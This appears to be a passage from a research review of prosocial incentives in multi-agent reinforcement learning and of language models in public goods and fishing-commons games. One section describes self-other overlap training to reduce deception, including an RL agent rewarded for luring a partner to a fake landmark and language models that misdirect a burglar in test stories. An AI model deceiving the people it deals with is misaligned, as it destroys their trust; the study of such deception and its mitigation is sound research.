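With an SVO penalty or an SVO prompt, researchers specify how much other players should count. Some researchers have instead tried to produce prosocial behaviour from information an agent already has about itself, and they use "empathy" for two different techniques. In perspective-taking, an agent imagines itself in another's position to predict what the other will do or how well it will fare. In self-other overlap, researchers train a network to have similar internal activity when dealing with itself and when dealing with others.

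### Predicting others and caring about them

In *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019), an early example of perspective-taking, a small agent simulates another agent's perspective to try to behave less harmfully. In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024), Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues object that this method is hard to scale because it relies on hand-coded mechanisms.

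Understanding another player's position doesn't by itself give an agent a reason to help. Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, separated the two in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Their agents are neither language models nor reinforcement learners. They predict the partner's next move, then favour the action with the higher value of

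$$(1-\lambda)\,(\text{own expected payoff}) + \lambda\,(\text{partner's expected payoff}).$$

With the payoffs from the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma example, cooperating beats defecting by $5\lambda - p - 1$, where $p$ is the chance that the partner cooperates. Cooperating is therefore better only if the empathy weight $\lambda$ exceeds 0.2 when the partner is certain to defect, or 0.4 when the partner is certain to cooperate. These are the 14° and 34° thresholds of the weighted-sum SVO, written as weights instead of angles, so "empathy" here is the same motive as that SVO.

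In pairs with equal weights, both agents cooperated in half of all rounds at a weight of about 0.40, and in more than 80% at 0.50. Agents that learned to predict their partners but had a weight of zero kept defecting. An agent that learned to predict its partner and had a weight of 0.6 kept cooperating even when the partner's weight was zero, and earned 5 points less than the partner every round. This happened because the formula doesn't lower the weight when a partner exploits the agent.

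### Rewarding influence

Modelling other agents can raise cooperation without any concern for them. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave small agents an intrinsic reward for changing what others do. An agent $k$ considers the other actions it could have taken, and compares how agent $j$ responds to its actual action with how $j$ responds on average:

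$$c_k = \sum_{j\neq k} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(a_j \mid a_k, s_j)\;\big\|\;p(a_j \mid s_j)\,\big].$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Suppose a neighbour normally turns left half the time, but turns left 90% of the time after agent $k$ steps forward. The reward is about 0.37, whether the left turn takes the neighbour to an apple or away from one. The neighbour's payoff doesn't appear in the formula, so the reward is not a prosocial motive.

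The influence reward nevertheless raised the collective return in both Cleanup and Harvest, even compared with agents that could see everyone's actions but got no reward for influence. In one Cleanup group, the influencer moved only when it was going after an apple. A neighbour that saw it move could infer that there was an apple outside its own view, so the neighbour had reason to watch the influencer.

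Jaques and colleagues warn that an agent might also influence others in uncooperative ways. They expect this to happen less when agents influence each other through messages, because a listener that learns only from the game's rewards can ignore messages that don't help it.

### How LASE decides what to give away

In *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, Kong, Huang and colleagues (2024) describe small agents, called LASE, that estimate how much each co-player's action helps them and give that co-player a share of their reward in return.

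Agent $i$ learns a function $Q_i$ that estimates its own future reward from what it sees and what everyone does. It compares the estimate for $j$'s actual action with the average over the actions $j$ might have taken, holding everyone else's actions fixed. The share it gives to $j$ is

$$w^{ij} = \frac{Q_i(a_j) - \sum_{a'}\hat\pi_j(a')\,Q_i(a')}{(N-1)\,(\max Q_i - \min Q_i)},$$

where $\hat\pi_j(a')$ is the probability that $i$ assigned to each of $j$'s actions, $N$ is the number of agents, and the maximum and minimum run over $j$'s actions. If the result is negative, the agent gives nothing.

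For example, suppose agent $i$, in a group of four, expects a future reward of 10 if $j$ cleans and 4 if it doesn't, and estimates a 25% chance that $j$ will clean, for an average of 5.5. If $j$ does clean, $i$ gives $j$ $4.5/(3\times 6)$, or a quarter, of $i$'s own reward on that step. If $i$ had estimated a 90% chance, the share would be only about 3%.

The "empathy" is in how the agent gets those probabilities. One network converts agent $i$'s own view of the map into a guess at what $j$ sees. A second network, trained on $i$'s own rewards, predicts what an agent with that view would do. The first network learns to make these predictions match $j$'s real actions while keeping its guess close to $i$'s own view.

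Each agent learns from the reward it keeps plus the gifts it receives. Gifts come out of the giver's reward, so they leave the group's total unchanged. In LIO, an earlier gifting method from *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, the gift is not a share of the giver's own reward.

LASE is closer to reciprocity than to concern for others. Its formula measures what $j$ has done for $i$ and does not account for $j$'s needs. It also rewards only help that exceeds expectations, so a partner whose help is fully expected gets nothing.

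Kong and colleagues analysed what this does in a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 1.2 for a lone defector and −0.2 for its partner. If both players cooperate with probability $\theta$ and predict each other correctly, each gives away a share of $1-\theta$ whenever the other cooperates. Their equations imply that cooperating then yields $1-1.2\theta$ more than defecting, whatever the partner does. This advantage disappears at $\theta = 5/6$, so cooperation should settle at about 83%. The trained agents cooperated somewhat more often, at about 93%, while selfish agents ended up defecting.

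### LASE against the other methods

Kong and colleagues also tested LASE in four small grid games: Cleanup, a coin game, Stag Hunt and Snowdrift. In Snowdrift, a player who removes a snowdrift loses 4 points, and every player then gains 6. Groups of four LASE agents came close to the highest possible total in Stag Hunt and Snowdrift. In Cleanup and the coin game, they earned more than selfish or inequity-averse agents but less than agents that all learned from the group's total reward.

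The table shows the collective return in larger versions with eight agents, and equality scores from the four-agent version of Cleanup.

| Method | Cleanup, 8 agents | Snowdrift, 8 agents | Equality, 4-agent Cleanup |
|---|---|---|---|
| LASE | 56.5 | 232.6 | 0.80 |
| Inequity aversion | 20.8 | 227.8 | 0.71 |
| Social influence | 3.5 | 207.5 | 0.89 |
| LIO | 1.3 | 20.3 | 0.55 |
| Selfish | 0.1 | 135.0 | 0.82 |

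The lead over inequity aversion is large in Cleanup and tiny in Snowdrift. If the larger Snowdrift game kept the same payoffs, clearing all twelve drifts would have earned 528, and every method earned less than half of that. The selfish agents scored high on equality in Cleanup only because they all earned almost nothing.

The version of Cleanup in these tests is also unusual because it has no beams, so agents have to walk to the waste to remove it and can't fine each other. Without fines, envy can't help, though guilt produced most of the gains in Hughes and colleagues' Cleanup anyway. LIO had worked well for pairs of agents on small Cleanup maps, so its poor result here shows how much the setting matters. None of the games is a commons game like Harvest, where players would have to reward each other for leaving apples uneaten.

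In the Cleanup run that Kong and colleagues describe in detail, one agent did all the cleaning, earned nothing from the game and received the most gifts. The altruists in the SVO experiments divided the work similarly, but the cleaners' rewards stayed low. LASE narrowed the gap in rewards between cleaners and the other agents but did not close it. For comparison, a group of four in which three members earn the same and one earns nothing has an equality score of 0.75.

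LASE's clearest advantage over guilt is that it can work when only one agent in the group has it. When one LASE agent was placed with three selfish learners, it got one of them to clean by rewarding it, while the LASE agent and the other two learners collected apples. An agent that optimized for the group's total reward raised the collective return by a similar amount, but it did all the cleaning itself and earned nothing. With scripted partners, LASE gave the most reward to one that always cleaned and the least to one that never did.

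Perspective-taking contributed less to these results than gifting did. When Kong and colleagues removed perspective-taking and had agents treat all of a co-player's actions as equally likely, the collective return fell only modestly. However, the agents gave away more of their reward, and equality in Cleanup dropped from 0.80 to 0.69. Imagining a co-player's position seems mainly to have helped agents direct their gifts.

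### Self-other overlap in a small agent

Perspective-taking gives an agent a separate model of the other agent. Self-other overlap acts on the network's internal activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. Carauleanu and colleagues at AE Studio took the idea from neuroscience research showing that unusually altruistic people have more similar brain responses to their own distress and to other people's. They reasoned that deceiving others would be harder for a network that represents them much as it represents itself.

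The small-agent test used a game with two agents and two landmarks, a goal and a fake. Both agents earned reward for approaching the goal, but only the blue agent could tell which landmark was the goal. The red agent therefore followed blue, and got trapped if it reached the fake. The researchers trained one honest blue agent and one deceptive one, which earned extra reward when red was close to the fake landmark. The deceptive agent learned to lead red to the fake landmark first and then go to the goal.

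They then trained the deceptive agent for another 10,000 episodes with an additional loss, a quantity that training reduces:

$$L = \mathrm{MSE}(A_{\text{self}}, A_{\text{other}}) + \mathrm{MSE}(v_{\text{current}}, v_{\text{baseline}}).$$

MSE is the mean squared error, the average squared difference between two lists of numbers. $A_{\text{self}}$ holds the activations of the network's two hidden layers when red is out of blue's sight. The researchers get $A_{\text{other}}$ by editing the same observation so that red appears nearby, then running the network again. The second term compares the agent's velocity with that of the original deceptive agent. This keeps the network from losing its skills while training makes the activations match.

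The agent was still rewarded for deception throughout, but it ended up behaving much more like the honest one. Carauleanu and colleagues counted its moves towards the fake landmark while red was nearby, and found fewer of them under most definitions of a deceptive move. Average overlap alone could also distinguish the original honest and deceptive agents every time, given at least 500 episodes per run.

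The change in behaviour could also come from blue learning to ignore red. "Self" here means that red is out of sight and "other" means that red is in sight, so the loss trains blue to react less to red. A blue agent that ignores red goes straight to the goal, which is honest behaviour in this game. The experiment therefore can't distinguish an agent that identifies with its partner from one that has stopped noticing it.

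### The same loss in language models

For language models, the researchers replaced the edited observations with pairs of sentences. One sentence says that "you" plan to steal an object and asks which room you would suggest to yourself. The other is identical except that the thief is called Bob. Fine-tuning then reduces

$$L = \mathrm{MSE}(A_{\text{self}}, A_{\text{other}}),$$

where the activations come from a single attention layer. There is no second term to protect the model's abilities.

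In the test, the model and a burglar called Bob both want to steal an expensive object. Only the model knows which room holds the object, and Bob asks it where to look. Pointing him to the room with a cheap object instead counts as deception. Carauleanu and colleagues trained three open-weight models five times each, and tested each trained model on 250 versions of the story with new objects and rooms. They also tried two stories that were less like the original, a treasure hunt and an escape room. MT-Bench is a general test of ability, scored out of 10.

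| | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 27B | CalmeRys 78B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive answers before training | 73.6% | 100% | 100% |
| With a prompt asking for honesty | 73.2% | 100% | 100% |
| After overlap training | 17.3% | 9.4% | 2.7% |
| Treasure hunt, before and after | 100%, 99.7% | 100%, 0% | 99.6%, 0% |
| Escape room, before and after | 98.8%, 59.2% | 98.8%, 6.6% | 100%, 0.5% |
| MT-Bench, before and after | 7.26, 7.30 | 8.81, 8.40 | 8.96, 8.50 |

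Training changed the models' answers, while an instruction to be honest had no effect. The two larger models' MT-Bench scores fell by about 5% after training. The smallest model's score did not fall measurably, but its honesty did not carry over to the treasure hunt. The conference abstract of *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* reports that Mistral's deception rate fell from 95.2% to 15.9%, which is a different starting rate from the other version of the paper but roughly the same final rate.

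It is less certain that overlap caused the improvement. In Gemma, the researchers' first measure of overlap, averaged over one type of layer, did not change. They then checked the attention layers, where the difference between self and other had shrunk by about 30%.

The burglar test also cannot distinguish an honest model from one that has merely learned to name the room with the expensive object. That room is always the honest answer, and it is also the answer the model would give itself. A story in which Bob wants the cheap object would distinguish them, because the model would then have to account for a goal that differs from its own.

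That problem also matters outside the test, because a useful model has to keep its own wants and the user's apart. Someone who asks an assistant for coffee wants it to bring them a cup, not to get one for itself. Carauleanu and colleagues checked for this problem by asking the models where Bob would think an object was when he had seen it somewhere other than its actual location. The two smaller models still answered correctly every time, and the largest model's accuracy fell from 100% to 95.2%. This shows that the models could still track a belief different from their own, but it did not test whether they could serve a different goal.

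### Criticisms and alternatives

Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan (2026), in *Artificial Empathy*, call self-other overlap "primarily intuition-driven" and point out that it depends on finding the right representations of self and other inside the network. The two experiments support this. In the small agent, "other" meant a nearby agent, while in the language models it meant a name in place of a pronoun. The researchers could easily reuse the method of comparing activations across the two architectures, but they had to decide again what to compare.

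Their alternative returns to perspective-taking. An agent that has already learned one task watches a grid and looks for movement it can explain as the result of choices like its own. In a first test, an agent trained to collect food watched another agent heading for an edge of the map and a decoy moving at random. It learned to imitate the purposeful agent and performed nearly as well. But it only infers the other agent's goal. Kuhn and colleagues leave acting on that goal to future work, and Albarracin and colleagues' results suggest that this step won't follow from prediction alone.

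*Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment* (2025) suggests that shared representations might develop without a special loss. It argues that a network of the right size has to reuse the same patterns across situations, while an oversized one can memorise each situation separately. It adds that agents have more reason to cooperate when their rewards depend on each other. If so, the structure of the game might produce part of the effect designers want from an overlap loss.

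Supporters and critics also disagree about how long the effect would last. Supporters see an advantage in training the representations directly, because a deceptive model could learn to produce honest-looking answers without becoming honest. Critics reply that overlap training still only changes the weights, and that a sufficiently capable model would still distinguish itself from the user. Carauleanu and colleagues suggest that a model might deceive itself, or become incoherent only on the kinds of sentence used in training. All their language model results come from short stories in which the model answers a single question.

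### From honesty to contribution

Reducing deception does not necessarily increase cooperation. In the pot game, a player can truthfully announce that it will keep its dollar. Honesty could provide the reassurance that players need in a Stag Hunt, but it could not make a greedy player contribute. The burglar test doesn't measure generosity. The model gives up the object by answering honestly, but it was trained on pairs about which room to recommend, not about how much Bob's gain is worth.

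Carauleanu and colleagues propose a version that would come closer to a prosocial motive, in which a model represents the user's preferences and its own more similarly. To test it in a public goods game, researchers could train a model on pairs such as "you receive the money" and "Bob receives the money", then measure its contributions. They would also need comparison models given the same amount of fine-tuning on unrelated pairs, and a version of the game in which contributing wastes money, to check that the model hadn't just learned to say "contribute".

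The existing loss could be tried unchanged on small agents in Cleanup and Harvest, but its effect is hard to predict. An agent alone on the map has nobody to free-ride on, and Perolat and colleagues' lone agent harvested sustainably. If overlap training made agents in a group behave as they would alone, they might clean the river and leave the last apples. But the loss only penalizes differences between activations with and without others in view, so an agent that strips every patch in both cases can satisfy it equally well.

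## Language models in written public goods and commons games

Without an added prosocial reward or an assigned orientation, language models seem to behave inconsistently in social dilemmas. Some contribute nearly everything they have to a public good, while others contribute almost nothing. DeepSeek-R1 is one of the most persistent free-riders, but it is also one of the best at sustaining the fish stock in a shared lake.

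### A public goods game with rewards and punishments

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, adapted a game that economists had run with people. Seven copies of one model play 15 rounds. In each round, every agent joins either a group with sanctions or one without. It then receives 20 tokens and decides how many to put into its group's pot, which the software multiplies by 1.6 and splits equally among the group's members.

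Each agent also has a second set of 20 tokens, which members of the sanctioning group can spend on one another. Each token spent costs the giver 1 token and either gives the recipient 1 as a reward or takes 3 from them as a punishment.

If all seven join the same group and contribute everything, each gets $1.6 \times 20 = 32$ tokens from the pot and keeps the second 20, for a total of 52. If nobody contributes, each has 40. But an agent gets back only $1.6/7$, or about 0.23, of each token it contributes. An agent that keeps its first 20 tokens while the other six contribute theirs ends the round with 67.4, 15.4 more than if it had contributed too.

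If each of the other six spends one punishment token on the free-rider, the free-rider loses 18 tokens, so free-riding is no longer profitable.

The table shows the results, with free-riding defined as contributing 5 tokens or fewer. The last five models were trained to reason step by step. The human figures come from the original experiment, and the share choosing sanctions is from its final rounds.

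| Player | Average contribution | Chose sanctions | Free-riding | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% | not reported | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 30% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 |
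| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 7% | 0.22 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 51% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 69% | 0.60 |

The four models without reasoning training contributed more than the reasoning models, and their groups kept cooperating over the 15 rounds. Groups of o1-mini drifted towards contributing nothing. At low and medium effort, o3-mini settled on contributing about 10 tokens and stayed there whatever happened. The other two reasoning models swung between cooperating and defecting, though each was run only once.

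People punished more often than they rewarded, while every model rewarded more often than it punished. Llama's agents still punished a good deal. A reward token only moves wealth between agents, whereas a punishment token destroys 4 tokens in total. Llama's contributions should have left its agents with about 51.2 tokens per round, but they averaged 46.8. Under these rules only punishment can account for the difference, which comes to roughly one punishment token per agent per round. GPT-4o almost never punished and earned 48.1, more than Llama, although it contributed less.

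o3-mini at high effort averaged 37 tokens in its single run, less than the 40 it would have had if nobody had contributed or punished. Envious agents in Harvest wasted their gains in a similar way.

### Why some models contributed

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave the models the rules and each agent's running total, without stating a goal, and asked for a decision with reasons. They then used GPT-4o to classify the reasons. The consistently cooperative models gave building cooperation as a reason in 92% of contribution decisions, compared with 28% for o1-mini. Arguments for free-riding appeared in 28% of o1-mini's decisions and almost never in those of the cooperative models.

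However, the stated reasons for about 85% of the cooperative models' decisions also included raising their own payoff. Llama contributed all 20 tokens partly because, by its account, a bigger pot would earn it more. This reasoning is wrong for the contribution alone, which returns only 4.6 of the 20 tokens to Llama. It could be right in the sanctioning group if the other players reward contributors generously. A high contribution could therefore reflect concern for others, an expectation of rewards or an arithmetic error.

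Changing the multiplier gives some idea of which. At a multiplier of 1.6, contributing a token costs its owner a net 0.77 tokens and gives the other six players 1.37 in total. Leaving sanctions aside, an agent that values others' tokens at a fraction $w$ of its own should contribute if $w$ is above 0.56. This threshold rises to 0.81 at a multiplier of 1.2 and falls to 0.30 at 2.5.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tried both values of the multiplier, with one run each. Llama contributed 94% of its tokens each time, which would require either a very high $w$ or a habit of contributing that depends little on the payoffs. o1-mini's contributions fell from 27% to 7% of its tokens when the multiplier rose to 2.5, even though each token contributed then lost the contributor less and gained the group more. No fixed weight on others' payoffs, of the kind designers write into a small agent's reward,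 would produce that drop.

### A lake that doubles every month

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a written commons game that many later experiments extend. Five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately chooses how much to catch. The software carries out all the catches at once and announces them, and the agents discuss what happened. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, fishing ends permanently. The game lasts 12 months. Two other scenarios apply the same rules to a pasture and a polluted river.

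With a full lake, the group can take 50 tons every month, or 10 each, which gives each agent 120 tons over the year. If each agent takes 20 tons in the first month, the lake is empty and nobody catches anything for the rest of the year.

An agent can gain by overfishing slightly. Suppose one of the five agents takes 11 tons instead of 10. The remaining 49 tons grow to 98, so the group has to cut its next catch from 50 tons to 48 to fill the lake again. If everyone shares the cut equally, each agent loses 0.4 tons. The agent that overfished is still 0.6 tons better off, while the other four lose 1.6 tons between them.

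Even so, a selfish agent has a strong reason not to empty the lake, but no such reason to cooperate in a public goods game played once. Most models available in 2024 emptied the lake anyway. Groups of GPT-4o agents sustained the resource for the full year in 53% of runs, compared with 47% for Claude 3 Opus, 40% for GPT-4 Turbo and 20% for Qwen-110B. Most other models never did, and several used up everything in the first month.

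Piatti and colleagues attribute this mainly to poor foresight. They tested the models separately on related skills. Scores on predicting how the stock would change after a given catch accounted for 69% of the differences between models in survival time. Scores on working out a safe catch, given a guess about what the others would do, accounted for 82%. Perolat and colleagues' small agents had a different problem, since they could learn to harvest sustainably when alone.

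Piatti and colleagues also tried a remedy from moral philosophy called universalisation, which asks what would happen if everybody acted the same way. They added a sentence to each agent's memory stating that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount. Average survival rose by four months, and the total catch rose too. But the added sentence gave the agents the sustainable limit, which weaker models had trouble calculating. The improvement may therefore have come more from the number than from the moral question.

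Discussion also helped. When the researchers removed it for the four most successful models, overuse rose by about 22%. The agents had mostly used their discussions to negotiate catch limits, usually at or below the sustainable level.

These agreements were fairly fragile. In another test, four GPT-4o agents fished together for three months before a fifth joined that had been told to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The survival rate fell from 53% to 33%, and the catch was divided much less equally. In some runs, the established agents persuaded the newcomer to take less.

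*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), a more recent extension, lets five agents govern themselves by writing and voting on laws, which can fine members for large catches, move resources between them or expel someone. When fish were plentiful, self-government raised the share of communities that survived intact by 22.5 percentage points. When the lake could not feed all five agents, it gave no such advantage. Agents wrote laws that would have saved the group, including some that removed a member, but then voted them down. Poor foresight can't fully explain that failure, because the agents had already found a solution.

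### Fishing without a payoff formula

GovSim gives agents the exact rule for how the fish grow back, so a capable model can calculate the sustainable catch or recall it from its training data. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) withheld that rule in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*. Their agents choose how hard to fish, see what they caught, and must eat a fixed amount every round. They also see how a few randomly chosen neighbours are doing, and may imitate them or give up some of their own payoff to punish them. At the end of each round, every agent proposes a rule in plain language and the group votes.

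The lake is also less forgiving. If $R$ is the stock left after fishing and $K$ is the most the lake can hold, it regrows by

$$rR\left(1-\frac{R}{K}\right).$$

The lake grows fastest when it is half full, at $rK/4$ per round. That is 5% of capacity in the "harsh" setting ($r=0.2$) and 15% in the "rich" setting ($r=0.6$), compared with up to 50% in GovSim. A run ends when the lake collapses or the first agent starves, so agents can also fail by taking too little.

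The experiment did include some engineered motives. Each agent started with a short norm in its prompt, either altruistic, such as preserving the lake for future generations, or selfish, such as catching as much as possible while fish were abundant. In the rich lake, however, the choice of model explained 28% of the variation in survival time, while the mix of starting norms explained only 2%.

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, did best in the rich lake. Its groups often reached the 50-round limit, while groups of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 lasted about 30 rounds. R1 adjusted its proposed fishing effort early and cautiously raised it later, whereas GPT-4o hardly changed its proposals. Smaller models often lasted longer with selfish norms, because altruistic groups sometimes caught too little to eat. Small RL agents with a 90° social value orientation made a similar mistake in Harvest, where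 they left apples unpicked.

In the harsh lake, altruistic norms helped the larger models, while the smaller ones collapsed early under either norm. Llama-3.3-70B, the most generous contributor in the public goods game, survived significantly less time than GPT-4o. That fits the earlier prediction that models with much guilt and little envy would be better at providing public goods than at protecting commons. But nobody measured Llama's guilt or envy in these games, and poor planning would explain its result just as well.

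Gupta and colleagues then removed voting, imitation or both, using three of the models. Groups lasted 16 rounds on average with neither, 18 with only imitation and 27 with only voting. Groups that started out selfish did especially well with only voting, lasting 38 rounds. Imitation may have made those groups less stable, because an agent that has just overfished looks successful and others copy it. Gupta and colleagues left punishment in place throughout, so the comparison doesn't show whether it helped.

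### Does reasoning cause free-riding?

R1's success in the commons is some evidence against the claim that reasoning makes models less cooperative. The evidence for that claim comes mostly from games in which a player loses points by cooperating. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) uses a single-round public goods game in which four players' contributions are doubled and split equally, so each player gets back half a point for every point they contribute. The table shows how many times out of 100 each model contributed.

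| Models compared | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 96 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version | 100 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 23 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking off and on | 99 | 93 |

Most of these pairs differ in their training as well as in whether they reason before answering, so Li and Shirado also tested a single model, GPT-4o, by having it work through the decision in steps. Its contribution rate fell from 96% to 33% with 15 steps. But GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one example the last step was to ensure self-interest, so the procedure may have introduced some of the selfishness they observed.

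Reasoning models also affected the players around them. Over ten rounds, groups of four GPT-4o agents earned 3,932 points on average, compared with 740 for groups of four o1 agents. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding, and GPT-4o contributed less as the game went on.

Later experiments make reasoning look less important. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models in MoralSim, a set of repeated two-player public goods games and Prisoner's Dilemmas. With a neutral description and no stated goal, the reasoning model o3-mini and GPT-4o both cooperated 20% of the time, while DeepSeek-V3, which has no reasoning training, cooperated 6% of the time. However, the two lowest rates were from reasoning models, with R1 at 1% and Qwen-3-235B at 0%.

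*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models defect with or without reasoning. In its public goods game, three players each hold one point and the pot grows by half. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-30B almost always defected in one-shot versions of this game and three other dilemmas. Gemini defected whether its reasoning was on or off. The researchers speculate that developers now train even ordinary models on written reasoning, which would make the difference between ordinary and reasoning models less clear.

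GPT-4o, the oldest model, was the only one that still cooperated regularly, and it contributed in only about 20% of public goods games. It had contributed 96% of the time in Li and Shirado's version, even though in both games the contributor got back exactly half a point for each point given. Contributions benefited the other players less in CoopEval, but the instructions probably mattered more, because Tewolde and colleagues told each player to maximise its own total points and asked GPT-4o to reason step by step.

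A model's developer may affect how much it cooperates more than reasoning does. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, compared 25 models, mostly in repeated games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The developer explained more of the variation than reasoning ability, size or generation did. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time, and its thinking version cooperated 26.5% of the time.

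Cooperation fell across several generations of OpenAI's small models, from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, but rose from 8% to 57% across Google's Flash models. OpenAI's larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48% of the time. The rise among Google's models is evidence against the claim that better reasoning steadily erodes cooperation.

### A weaker motive, or better play for points?

A model that free-rides may care less about the other players, or it may be better at pursuing the points that the prompt describes. A single decision can't show which, because either would lead the model to keep its tokens. The two explanations predict different behavior when cooperating becomes profitable, because a model playing for points should then start to cooperate with no change in how it values others.

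Tewolde and colleagues tested rules that selfish players could use to support cooperation. One rule let players propose and sign payment contracts. In the three-player public goods game, contributing normally leaves a player half a point worse off. If a contract pays each contributor 1 point, half from each of the other two players, contributing leaves a player half a point better off whatever the others do. When everyone contributes, the payments cancel out and each player ends up with 1.5 points, compared with 1 point if no one contributes.

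In that game, 94% of the contracts the models proposed made contributing the best choice regardless of what others did. The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved across all four dilemmas, where 0 means universal defection and 1 means full cooperation. The last column shows the result after a simulated population shifted towards the models that earned the most.

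| Added rule | All models equally common | After selection for high earners |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, with new partners each round | 0.23 to 0.32 | not tested |
| Repeated play with the same partners | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| A mediator that can act for the players | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Payment contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Selection for high earners removed the little cooperation that existed without these rules, but made cooperation almost complete with them. Most of the models' written justifications for cooperating under the rules referred to their own payoff. This is strong evidence that the models can pursue points competently, but weak evidence about whether they also care about other players, because the instructions told them to maximise their own score. A model with a strong prosocial motive might defect here because it follows instructions.

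The weak results for reputation show that the models don't always find the profitable form of cooperation. In theory, all these rules can support full cooperation, but the models cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history. Public goods games also remained difficult when models had a different reason to cooperate. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), players received a score for how similar they were to one another, which can make cooperation sensible because similar players tend to choose alike. DeepSeek and Gemma still cooperated at most 42% of the time in the public goods game.

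The final round of a repeated game is a better test of motive than earlier rounds, because cooperating can no longer influence what the other player does. In Affonso's ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round 9 but never in round 10, so it had evidently been cooperating for the sake of later rounds. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 still cooperated about 57% of the time in round 10, whereas people typically do so 10% to 20% of the time. That could reflect a preference for cooperating, but Affonso notes that these models may not be inclined to apply end-of-game logic.

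MoralSim offers another test, because its partners follow a fixed script and cooperating never improves their behaviour. In some versions, Backmann and colleagues described defecting as a moral wrong, such as misreporting earnings to a business partner, while keeping ethics and payoff in conflict. Every model cooperated more in these versions. GPT-4o and o3-mini both cooperated 20% of the time in the neutral version, but GPT-4o rose to 68% and o3-mini to only 47%. Because they started at the same rate, the gap looks like a weaker response to moral considerations in o3-mini rather than better play for points. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 showed no such clear difference, rising by 17 and 15 percentage points, and both still defected most of the time.

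## Language models playing Cleanup and Harvest

Guo and colleagues tested eight recent language models in OpenCleanup and OpenHarvest, the two games in OpenSocialJax. No other experiment comes closer to the gridworlds where researchers first tested engineered guilt and envy. Contributing in Cleanup takes more steps than in a written public goods game, where a model just names a number. The model has to find the river, clear the waste and give up time in the orchard while other agents eat. The agents have no engineered motive, and under the rules in their prompt, each one scores only for what it eats itself.

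The models were Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6-Sol, GPT-6-Luna and five open-weight models: Gemma 4 31B, GLM-5.3-Flash, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-4B. In the main experiment, each team consisted of five copies of one model that couldn't communicate or see one another's scores. Each team played only three combinations of map and hidden rules per game, with five trials on each, so small differences between models may be due to chance.

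### Who cleans the river

Cleaning is harder in OpenCleanup than in the original game. Waste comes in five colours and three shades, and an agent has to lighten dark waste twice before clearing it. Each stage needs a different tool, made from one of the hidden pairs. In the first trial, most teams took about 60 to 70 steps to clear any waste. From the second trial on, most needed 10 to 25, and almost every model earned more.

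For several models the gain didn't last, because fewer agents went on cleaning. Guo and colleagues measure this with the effective number of cleaners,

$$\frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2},$$

where $s_i$ is agent $i$'s share of the team's cleaning. If all five agents clean equally, the number is 5. If one does 60% of the work and the others 10% each, it is 2.5. The number fell over the trials for nearly every model, including Claude Opus 5.5, which kept the most agents involved. The exception was Qwen3.5-4B, the smallest model, whose agents were still learning how to make the tools.

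A lower number of cleaners could also mean that the team had divided the work sensibly, since two specialists may clean as much as five part-time cleaners. Guo and colleagues therefore checked how much waste each team cleared in total. Teams of Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 kept clearing a lot of waste, and their returns stayed steady or rose. Teams of GPT-6-Sol, GPT-6-Luna, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek cleaned noticeably less in later trials and earned less, which suggests free-riding.

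The agents' notes show how the free-riding developed. In the second trial of one GPT-6-Luna game, one agent ate 39 apples without entering the river, while a teammate cleared 49 cells and ate nothing. The first agent concluded that staying in the orchard had worked well. Another note reads, "I can rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting."

Small RL agents make much the same mistake as language models. An agent sees how many apples it collects but not how many of them depended on other agents' cleaning, so it credits its own harvesting. A small agent's weights shift towards harvesting over thousands of episodes. A language model can write the wrong lesson into its notes after one good trial, even though its prompt explains that apples grow only while the river is clean enough.

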